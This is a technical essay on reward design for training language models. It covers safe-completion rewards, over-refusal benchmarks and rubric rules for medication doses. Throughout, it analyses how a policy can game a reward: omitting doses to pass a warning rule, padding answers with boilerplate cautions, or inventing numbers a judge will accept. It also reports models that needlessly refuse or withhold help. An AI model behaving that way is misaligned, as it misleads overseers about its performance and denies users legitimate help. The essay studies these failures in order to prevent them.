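OpenAI changed this with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too much on the user's apparent intent. Many questions about biology or computer security are "dual-use", meaning that the same information can serve a student or an attacker. Their method grades what the answer contains. One reward model scores its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

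$$r = h \cdot s$$

Severe violations get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get an intermediate score. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Before this stage, the model imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a general level, and a refusal that redirects the user.

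A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores almost nothing, because its helpfulness is close to zero. On the paper's evaluation rubric, it gets 1 out of 4, the same as an off-topic reply. Safety education gets a 2, concrete alternatives or a partial answer get a 3, and a full answer gets a 4. The paper doesn't give the exact scores used in training, so the numbers below only illustrate the scoring of a request that the model can't safely answer in full.

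| Answer | h | s | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with unsafe detail | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Partial answer with safe guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with a brief reason | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer that lets unsafe detail slip in | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The refusal looks much better under the sum, where it collects a whole point for being safe. But every safe answer collects that point. For the first three answers, the sum is exactly 1 more than the product, so GRPO would treat a group made up of them identically under both rewards. In general,

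$$h \cdot s = (h + s) - 1 + (1-h)(1-s)$$

and the last term is zero unless an answer falls short on both helpfulness and safety.

The fourth answer does fall short on both. It scores 0.5 points less than refusing under the sum, but only 0.1 less under the product. If a policy's partial answers turn out safe with probability $p$, attempting one scores higher on average than refusing when $p$ is above 0.5 under the sum and above 0.17 under the product. Tripling the weight on safety in the sum raises its break-even to 0.83, while multiplying the whole product by three leaves its break-even at 0.17.

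The product discourages refusal because a refusal earns little reward, so a policy gives up little by attempting an answer. An attempt breaks even when its probability of being safe equals the refusal's helpfulness score divided by the attempt's, so the score given to a refusal matters. If a refusal scores 0, any attempt with some chance of being safe does better on average. If it scores 0.5, which a judge might give for good alternatives, the break-even probability is 0.83, and a policy that is less likely than that to give a safe answer would do better to redirect the user. This resembles factuality rewards that give a model credit for admitting ignorance.

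A safety judge that makes mistakes can also lead the policy to withhold detail from people with harmless questions. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a full answer 0 for safety half the time but always passes a partial answer. The full answer then averages 0.5, while the partial one earns 0.6. The refusal still earns only 0.1, so counting refusals would not reveal that users were getting less than they needed.

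### What changed in OpenAI's models

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared the released models o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained on safe-completions. The test used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness, which the researchers averaged over safe answers only, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point out of 4 on malicious ones. Replacing a bare refusal with one that includes safety education is enough to raise the score from 1 to 2, so the large gain doesn't mean the model gave malicious users much more information.

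Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's guidelines, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 is stronger than o3 in other ways too, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training. In that pair, safety on the biology prompts stayed level and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

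These results are consistent with the incentive in the formula but do not isolate its effect. The new training also changed the examples the model imitated, and the researchers did not test a sum of the same two scores. They report average helpfulness, but not how often each model refused harmless requests or left out a detail the user needed.

Some omissions are deliberate. In the paper's main example, a user asks for technical figures for setting off fireworks. GPT-5 withholds the figures, points to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. A licensed professional gets less than they asked for because the same figures could help someone cause harm. Withholding the figures is avoidance as defined for the dosage rule, but here OpenAI designed the reward to encourage it.

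### Refusals and withheld detail in 2026

More recent tests suggest that refusal is no longer the main failure on ambiguous requests, at least for most models. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts. Each set presents the same task with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. They scored 20 models by multiplying helpfulness by safety, much as OpenAI's reward does. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.56, and the average was 0.42.

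Unsafe answers caused most of the score loss on ambiguous prompts. When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a prompt safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one, so withheld help explains little of the loss. Outright refusals of ambiguous prompts were too rare to analyze. The researchers sorted the other answers by how the model handled the request.

| Answer to an ambiguous request | Judged unsafe |
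|---|---|
| General discussion of the original topic | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |
| Direct answer | 52% |

Leaving out the practical steps therefore did not reliably make an answer safe. A general discussion can still explain a weak point or a mechanism. However, the models chose how to answer each prompt, so general discussions may have been more common on riskier topics. The judge's harm ratings on ambiguous prompts were also further from the human average than a typical human's. Still, in the worked example, a partial answer earns its full 0.6 only if it is safe, and helping with a safer task seems the better way to make it so.

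Biology is an exception to the decline in refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), all three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus directly refused every dual-use biology prompt. Models that rarely refused often gave partial answers, and a ranking by refusal rate does not distinguish them from models that comply in full. Only 32% of those partial answers included a safety-related reason. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, so it is hard to measure how much detail the models withheld from the answers alone.

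Safer models don't necessarily refuse more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and how often a model refused these had no significant correlation with how often it carried out harmful ones. Individual models can be far too cautious, as Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions. A comparison across models can't show how a stronger safety reward would change any one of them.

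Anthropic's tests of later models gave mixed results. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, it found that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still handled harmful requests well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. None of these findings comes with a reward formula, so they don't show which incentive is responsible for the refusal rates.

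Users can also lose an answer for reasons unrelated to the model's training. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block some exchanges or pass them to a weaker model, and it accepts that they stop some harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. An evaluator looking for avoidance should test the model without these classifiers, or the classifiers' errors will look like a learned habit of refusing.

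### When declining is the better answer

For some requests, the incentive to attempt an answer is dangerous. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 point to the user, a refusal is worth nothing, and a serious mistake does 99 points of harm. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of being safe is above 99%, but the product in the earlier example favoured an attempt whenever that chance was above 17%. The product can't represent the difference in harm, because the reward can't fall further once safety reaches 0, and a catastrophic answer scores only 0.1 less than a brief refusal.

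Current models give safe answers to ambiguous requests much less than 99% of the time. When Uppaal and colleagues worded each request five ways, models answered all five versions safely for only 53% of requests on average. GPT-5.4 often included unsafe detail in its answer, even though it recognized the need for limits when asked about the prompt separately. Many of these failures would do little harm, but a needless refusal is much less harmful than a failure that could contribute to mass casualties.

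OpenAI's guidelines reserve refusal for clear cases. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even general information that would otherwise be allowed. The user's message triggers this rule, and a partial answer then violates it, so a refusal scores higher than an attempt to answer. The model can still explain its refusal and suggest something safe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims to make refusals more constructive, by adjusting a model's internal activity without changing which requests it refuses.

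Such rules depend on sorting requests correctly. In the training data of Mu and colleagues, human labels differed from the automatic ones on about one in ten of the prompts that the automatic system had marked for a hard refusal. If a harmless prompt had that label, the reward would teach the policy to refuse it, however well the weights fit the ranking. Before training, a developer can reduce this source of over-refusal by having people check the prompts marked for refusal, starting with those closest to ordinary questions.

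## Rewriting the dosage rule so that omission does not win

Sorting prompts before training also helps with the dosage rule. The rule "If the answer gives a dose, it must include warnings" applies to every prompt in the same way, although some users need a dose and others don't. Separating the two kinds of prompt lets a rule's author reward a dose only when the user needs one. The scores below are calculated from the reward formula, not measured on trained models.

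### Ranking the outcomes first

An answer needs to include a dose if someone asks how much paracetamol to take, but a dose is optional if they ask why they keep waking up with headaches. Before choosing any weights, the rule's author can rank three outcomes for each kind of prompt.

| What the answer does | User needs a dose | User doesn't need one |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose with the warnings | Best | Middle |
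| Gives no dose | Middle | Best |
| Gives a dose without the warnings | Worst | Worst |

The order of the lower two places in the middle column depends on the medicine. Leaving out the dose is much safer than giving a bare one for a strong opioid, but an author might reasonably prefer the bare dose for a mild skin cream.

A parent who asks what to do about a child's fever may need a dose without asking for one, so deciding what a prompt calls for requires working out what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI do this when they write rubrics for training. They read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that took the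 request literally would reward beginner vocabulary.

On prompts that call for a dose, the original rule already produces the order in the table, but giving a dose scores higher on average than leaving it out only if the policy includes the warnings more than half the time. As with the weights that Mu and colleagues fitted to rankings, whoever writes the rule has to choose a break-even probability as well as an order.

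The next table shows scores under several rewrites of the rule for a prompt that calls for a dose. The rest of the answer earns 6 of 8 points, as before. The last column compares giving a dose with giving neither a dose nor warnings.

| Version | Dose and warnings | Dose only | Warnings only | Neither | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, untriggered counts as met | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
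| Warnings required on this prompt | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.43 | none |
| One joint criterion worth 6 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Original rule, dose credit raised to 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2.5 instead of the rule | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 1.5 instead of the rule | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| Joint criterion and a penalty of 1 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

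### Moving the condition to the request

The simplest change is to make the rule depend on what the user needs, such as "If the user needs a dose, the answer must include warnings." The policy can't avoid this rule by leaving out the dose. Someone writing a rubric for a single prompt already knows whether the user needs a dose, so they can drop the "if" and write "Includes the warnings". This also helps because the judge that Tkachenko and colleagues use is given only the answer and one criterion, so it couldn't check a condition about the user's message.

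An answer with neither a dose nor warnings now scores 0.43 instead of 0.71, and the dose adds 2 points whether or not the warnings pass. But an answer that gives a dose without warnings now scores higher than one that gives no dose, contrary to the author's ranking.

An answer with warnings but no dose still earns 0.71, which encourages boilerplate. If the judge accepts a general warning when the answer omits the dose but requires specific warnings when it includes one, the break-even probability can return to 0.5. The policy could then reliably earn the 4 points by writing a vague caution and omitting the dose.

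### One criterion for the dose and its warnings

A joint criterion, "Gives the dose with its warnings", prevents that. In the example, it is worth 6 points, the sum of the two separate credits, and an answer earns them only if it gives both the dose and the warnings. Including the dose raises the expected score whenever the policy has any chance of getting the warnings right.

Much of the published advice on rubrics favors splitting this criterion. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, requires each criterion to test exactly one thing. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommends breaking up most criteria that contain "and", such as one asking for both the first US president and his number of terms. Tkachenko and colleagues agree in general but allow an exception where neither part has value alone, as with longitude and latitude. Mehta and colleagues recommend "maximum viable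 atomicity", meaning that a criterion should test the smallest *meaningful* unit. They warn that splitting further can reward answers that resemble good ones but are confidently wrong. A dose and its warnings fit this exception if the rubric's author considers a bare dose worthless or dangerous.

The joint criterion makes the reward sparse. If only 3% of answers comply, 61% of groups of 16 contain no compliant answer, and the criterion provides no signal in those groups. Keeping 2 points for the dose and putting 4 on the joint criterion would provide a signal there, as the activation links of Lv and colleagues do when warnings earn credit, but it would reward doses given without warnings. Showing the policy some good examples before reinforcement learning is probably safer.

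The joint criterion also scores a bare dose and no dose equally. An author who wants the bare dose to score lower can add a small penalty. With a penalty of 1, the scores follow the author's ranking, and giving a dose scores higher on average than omitting it once the policy includes the warnings in more than about one in seven of the answers that give a dose. Of the versions in the table, this one best fits a prompt that clearly calls for a dose.

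### Paying for the dose separately

Authors who can't remove the original rule, perhaps because a safety team has attached it to every rubric, can still raise the credit for the dose. At 4 points, the credit equals the weight of the rule, so a dose without warnings scores the same as no dose. Any chance of including the warnings then makes it worthwhile to give the dose. Above 4 points, even a dose without warnings scores higher than no dose.

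This credit belongs only in rubrics for prompts that call for a dose. If someone copies it into other rubrics, the policy earns points for telling people how much medicine to take when they asked about something else. The original rule doesn't prevent this, because an unwanted dose satisfies it as long as warnings are included.

A published rubric from Gunjal and colleagues rightly gives credit for recommending an appropriate dose. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and deducts 1 for the pitfall of failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered" (780 milliequivalents).

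A judge could read this "if" in two ways. It may be a condition on the answer, so that the deduction applies only to an answer recommending the full 780. Or it may describe the risk, so that every answer should mention what would happen if someone gave that much. Leaving out the dose avoids the deduction only under the first reading. The dose earns 5 points and the deduction is only 1, so the ambiguity hardly matters here, but with a heavier penalty it could determine whether including the dose raises the score.

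### How large the penalty should be

Replacing the rule with a penalty of $c$ points gives the author one number to adjust. The break-even probability is still $1 - v/c$, as under the original rule, where $v$ is the credit for the dose. Lowering the penalty from 4 to 2.5 reduces this probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and a dose without warnings still scores less than no dose. If the penalty is smaller than the credit, for example 1.5, stating a dose raises the score at any $p$, even for a policy that never writes a warning. That may be tolerable for the skin cream but not for the opioid.

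In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same kind of threshold for factual questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Measuring the dosage points relative to giving no dose and dividing them by $v$ puts both schemes on the same scale. Compliance then earns 1, and a violation loses $c/v - 1$. This loss equals $t/(1-t)$ when $t = 1 - v/c$.

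| Break-even probability | Loss for an error in Kalai's scheme | Dosage penalty c when v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 |

The paper prints a loss of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold, as some exams tell students how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. They argue that a single model can then be best at every threshold, whereas a hidden threshold forces developers to trade coverage against errors. With a dosage rubric, the policy normally can't see the penalty. The policy can also often raise $p$ simply by writing the warnings, whereas a student can't raise their chance of knowing someone's birthday during the exam. A threshold therefore makes most sense for hard obligations, where the policy may lack the knowledge it needs.

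Very large penalties may not have their intended effect. Scores in the framework of Rao and Callison-Burch cannot fall below zero, so a penalty of 20 in the worked example gives a break-even probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9.

Under GRPO, a larger penalty can also have no more effect than a smaller one, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the distance between them, as it did for the refusals in Gao and colleagues' study. If such a group contains only omissions and bare doses, the advantages are the same whether the penalty is 2.5 or 20, and their signs reverse only if the penalty is smaller than the credit.

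The size of the penalty does matter in a group with all three outcomes. In the earlier group of four compliant answers, six omissions and six bare doses, reducing the penalty from 4 to 2.5 changes the advantage of omission from +0.16 to −0.31. But a policy that rarely writes good warnings will produce few such groups, so training may favour omission even when $p$ is above the break-even value. In a full rubric the other criteria also vary, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

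He et al. studied this on questions with checkable answers, where the prompt stated a target confidence. In their training runs, most groups had only one or two distinct rewards, and the model ignored the target. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Because large penalties had made training unstable, they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. After these changes, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The same change to GRPO is worth considering when training relies on a carefully chosen penalty.

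Whether a penalty needs a negative or positive weight depends on its wording and on how the judge is told to mark it. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, tells its judge to mark a negative criterion as true only if the answer contains the fault, so "Gives a dose without warnings" would need a negative weight. Under a judge prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), an answer passes a criterion worded as something to avoid if that thing is absent, so "Avoids giving a dose without warnings" would need a positive weight.

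The penalty may not be worth including on prompts that call for a dose. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on rubrics with pitfalls, which are criteria that penalize mistakes, and another on rubrics without them. Both models scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suspect that pitfalls written by a language model often don't cover the mistakes that matter.

### Required, bonus and penalty criteria

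Surge AI's reward formula has separate terms for criteria an answer must meet, criteria that earn a bonus, and criteria that only cost points. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $R$, $B$ and $P$ be the required, bonus and penalty criteria. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} s_i + \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} s_i - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} (1 - s_i)$$

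An author could make the dose a required criterion when the user needs it and a bonus when it would only help. The author could then make the warning rule a penalty criterion.

The last term adds nothing to the score of an answer without a dose. But GRPO scores answers relative to one another, so on the warning rule that answer still scores $\beta/|P|$ higher than one that gives a dose without the warning. The incentive to omit is therefore the same as with any other penalty of that size, although Mehta and colleagues say the term penalizes violations "without rewarding mere avoidance". For the same reason, an answer that leaves out a bonus item scores lower relative to those that include it.

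The averages also make the break-even probability depend on unrelated criteria. If the dose is one of $n$ required criteria and the warning rule is one of $m$ penalty criteria, giving a dose pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{m}{n\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ and a single penalty criterion, the threshold is 0.5 in a rubric with 10 required criteria and 0.75 in one with 20. A more detailed rubric therefore makes the policy more cautious about stating doses, which few authors would expect. Assigning a fixed number of points to the dose and to the penalty avoids this.

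Mehta and colleagues made every criterion required in their instruction-following experiment, so it did not test the bonus and penalty terms. Training on about 900 prompts raised the share of criteria that Qwen3-4B met on new prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. This result supports writing rubrics as positive requirements, but they did not measure whether the model left out useful content.

### Naming the warnings

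Stock text can satisfy the word "warnings" in the rule. An example rubric in *Chasing the Tail*, for a question that asks for a diagnosis, gives 2 of its 20 points for a medical disclaimer or advice to seek care. Both sample answers call the condition an emergency, but neither gets those points. A policy could earn them by ending every answer with the same disclaimer.

A better criterion specifies what the warning must contain, for example "Says not to combine the tablets with other products that contain paracetamol". Mehta and colleagues recommend writing the correct fact into the criterion so that the judge can check the answer against it instead of having to recall the fact. The criterion should also require an explicit statement, because some judge prompts are lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch's default prompt counts a criterion as met even when the answer satisfies it only implicitly,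 through context or tone.

An author should fix the reward for omission before tightening the warnings, because tightening them first can create an incentive to drop the dose. Suppose stock text has kept $p$ near 1 under the original rule, and naming the warnings reduces it to 0.3. Giving a dose then averages 9.2 points, while omitting it earns 10. With the joint criterion and the small penalty, giving a dose averages 7.1 points and omitting it earns 6.

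Long lists of warnings are a problem whether they are graded together or separately. If a joint criterion requires five warnings and the policy includes each one independently 90% of the time, it passes only 59% of the time. Five separate credits would give more frequent feedback but would reward longer answers. Tkachenko and colleagues tell the model that looks for gaps in a rubric not to ask for caveats about things the user didn't raise. This limits padding, but a patient may not know which of their medicines is worth mentioning. A clinician should therefore decide which warnings to keep.

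A criterion that demands a specific number can also encourage an AI to invent one, because a judge that checks only for a number will reward a made-up one. Tkachenko and colleagues accept such a criterion only if the prompt supplies the number, ordinary reasoning can derive it, or it is common knowledge. If a child's dose depends on a weight that the parent hasn't given, the criterion could say "Asks for the child's weight or explains how to calculate the dose from it". This alternative belongs only in rubrics for prompts that omit the weight, because elsewhere it would let an answer earn credit without giving a dose.

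### When the answer alone shows that the rule applies

The rubric's author can't predict every dose from the prompt. If a nurse asks how to sleep after night shifts, one answer might suggest blackout curtains while another recommends melatonin and says how much to take. The author can't list every medicine an answer might bring up, so the rubric still needs a general response-triggered rule.

On these prompts, the rule should penalize a dose given without warnings and give no credit for stating a dose. An answer that omits the dose then never scores lower than one that includes it, which is what the author wants. But the policy may learn to withhold doses in general, even from users who need them. The training data should therefore include plenty of prompts where leaving out the dose loses points.

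A rule can also combine both kinds of trigger. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) turns rubrics into short Python programs with explicit branches. In its example, a penicillin allergy in the user's question activates a branch that penalizes recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a caveat. The policy can't deactivate this branch by leaving the allergy out of its answer, but the penalty still depends on what the answer recommends.

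Programs of this kind are weak at judging medical text. On HealthBench, the best one picked the better of two answers 53% of the time, about the same as ordinary rubrics with a language model as judge (52%) and well below GPT-5.5 comparing the answers directly (64%). Dhole and colleagues also warn that a policy could learn to trigger the programs' text checks without writing a good answer.

It is sensible to have a judge read the answer and a program apply the conditional logic. The judge decides whether the answer states a dose and whether it includes the named warnings. The program then looks up the points for that combination and that type of prompt. The judge never has to interpret an "if", and the rule's author can write the ranking into the lookup table. For the nurse's question, the table could give 0 for no dose, −1 for a dose with the warnings and −4 for a dose without them.

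### Four edited answers

At Surge AI, authors test each criterion on a reference answer before training. They grade the answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation until the author limited the criterion to repeated sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

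A conditional rule needs more than one such edit. Deleting the warnings should turn a pass into a fail, but deleting the dose as well may turn it back into a pass. An author can start with a good answer and make three more versions: one without the warnings, one without the dose, and one without either. Scoring all four with the full rubric gives an estimate of the break-even probability under the real judge:

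$$p^* = \frac{S_{\text{neither}} - S_{\text{dose only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{dose only}}}$$

For the original rule, $p^* = (10 - 8)/(12 - 8) = 0.5$. The rule's author doesn't need to know how the grader handles an untriggered rule, because the scores already reflect it. If $p^*$ is above the share of the policy's doses that come with acceptable warnings, the reward favours leaving the dose out. A negative value means that a dose without a warning scores higher than no dose.

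If the version with only warnings scores higher than the one with neither dose nor warnings, the judge is rewarding irrelevant cautions. The author should then use that higher score in the formula, since the policy could learn to omit the dose and keep the warnings. A fifth version that pairs the dose with a stock warning shows whether the judge accepts boilerplate. Someone should read the edited answers before they are scored, because language models often leave traces of what they were told to delete. Averaging over a few dozen prompts will reduce the effect of odd verdicts.

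This test finds only the loopholes the rule's author has thought of. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model look for others by writing the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. Another model, which sees the question and the answer but not the rubric, lists the answer's faults, and a third turns those faults into new criteria. Of the steps that add criteria, this one most improved agreement with experts' rubrics, raising the average rank correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. For the original dosage rule, the first model would probably write an answer that discusses the dose without stating it.

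### Trigger rate and compliance rate during training

The dosage rule's pass rate is misleading once training starts. Suppose that before training, the model gives a dose in 80% of its answers to users who need one, and includes the warnings in 40% of the answers that give a dose. The table compares two possible results of training.

| | Starting model | Avoidance | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
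| Answers with a dose (trigger rate) | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Doses with the warnings (compliance rate) | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers that pass the original rule | 52% | 97% | 92% |
| Answers with a dose and the warnings | 32% | 27% | 72% |

The policy that avoids doses has the highest pass rate, and its compliance rate is as good as the improved policy's. But it gives fewer users a dose with warnings than the model did before training. The trigger rate shows this problem, so the training log should record that rate separately from the compliance rate.

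He and colleagues measured the equivalent quantities in their experiments, namely how often the model declined to answer and how accurate it was when it answered. They also plotted right and wrong answers as shares of all responses to competition mathematics problems. As the required confidence rose, the share of wrong answers fell much faster than the share of right answers, which hardly changed while the required confidence was low. A successful dosage rule should produce a similar pattern, with doses without warnings disappearing while doses with warnings remain or increase.

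The comparison with the starting model should use prompts that the policy never trains on and that a clinician has marked as calling for a dose. On prompts that don't call for one, a falling trigger rate may be an improvement. If each model answers each prompt once, a fall from 80% to 70% is nearly four standard errors with 500 prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but less than two with 100. Other criteria, such as a length limit, can also make doses rarer, so a second training run without the dosage rule would help show whether the rule caused the fall.
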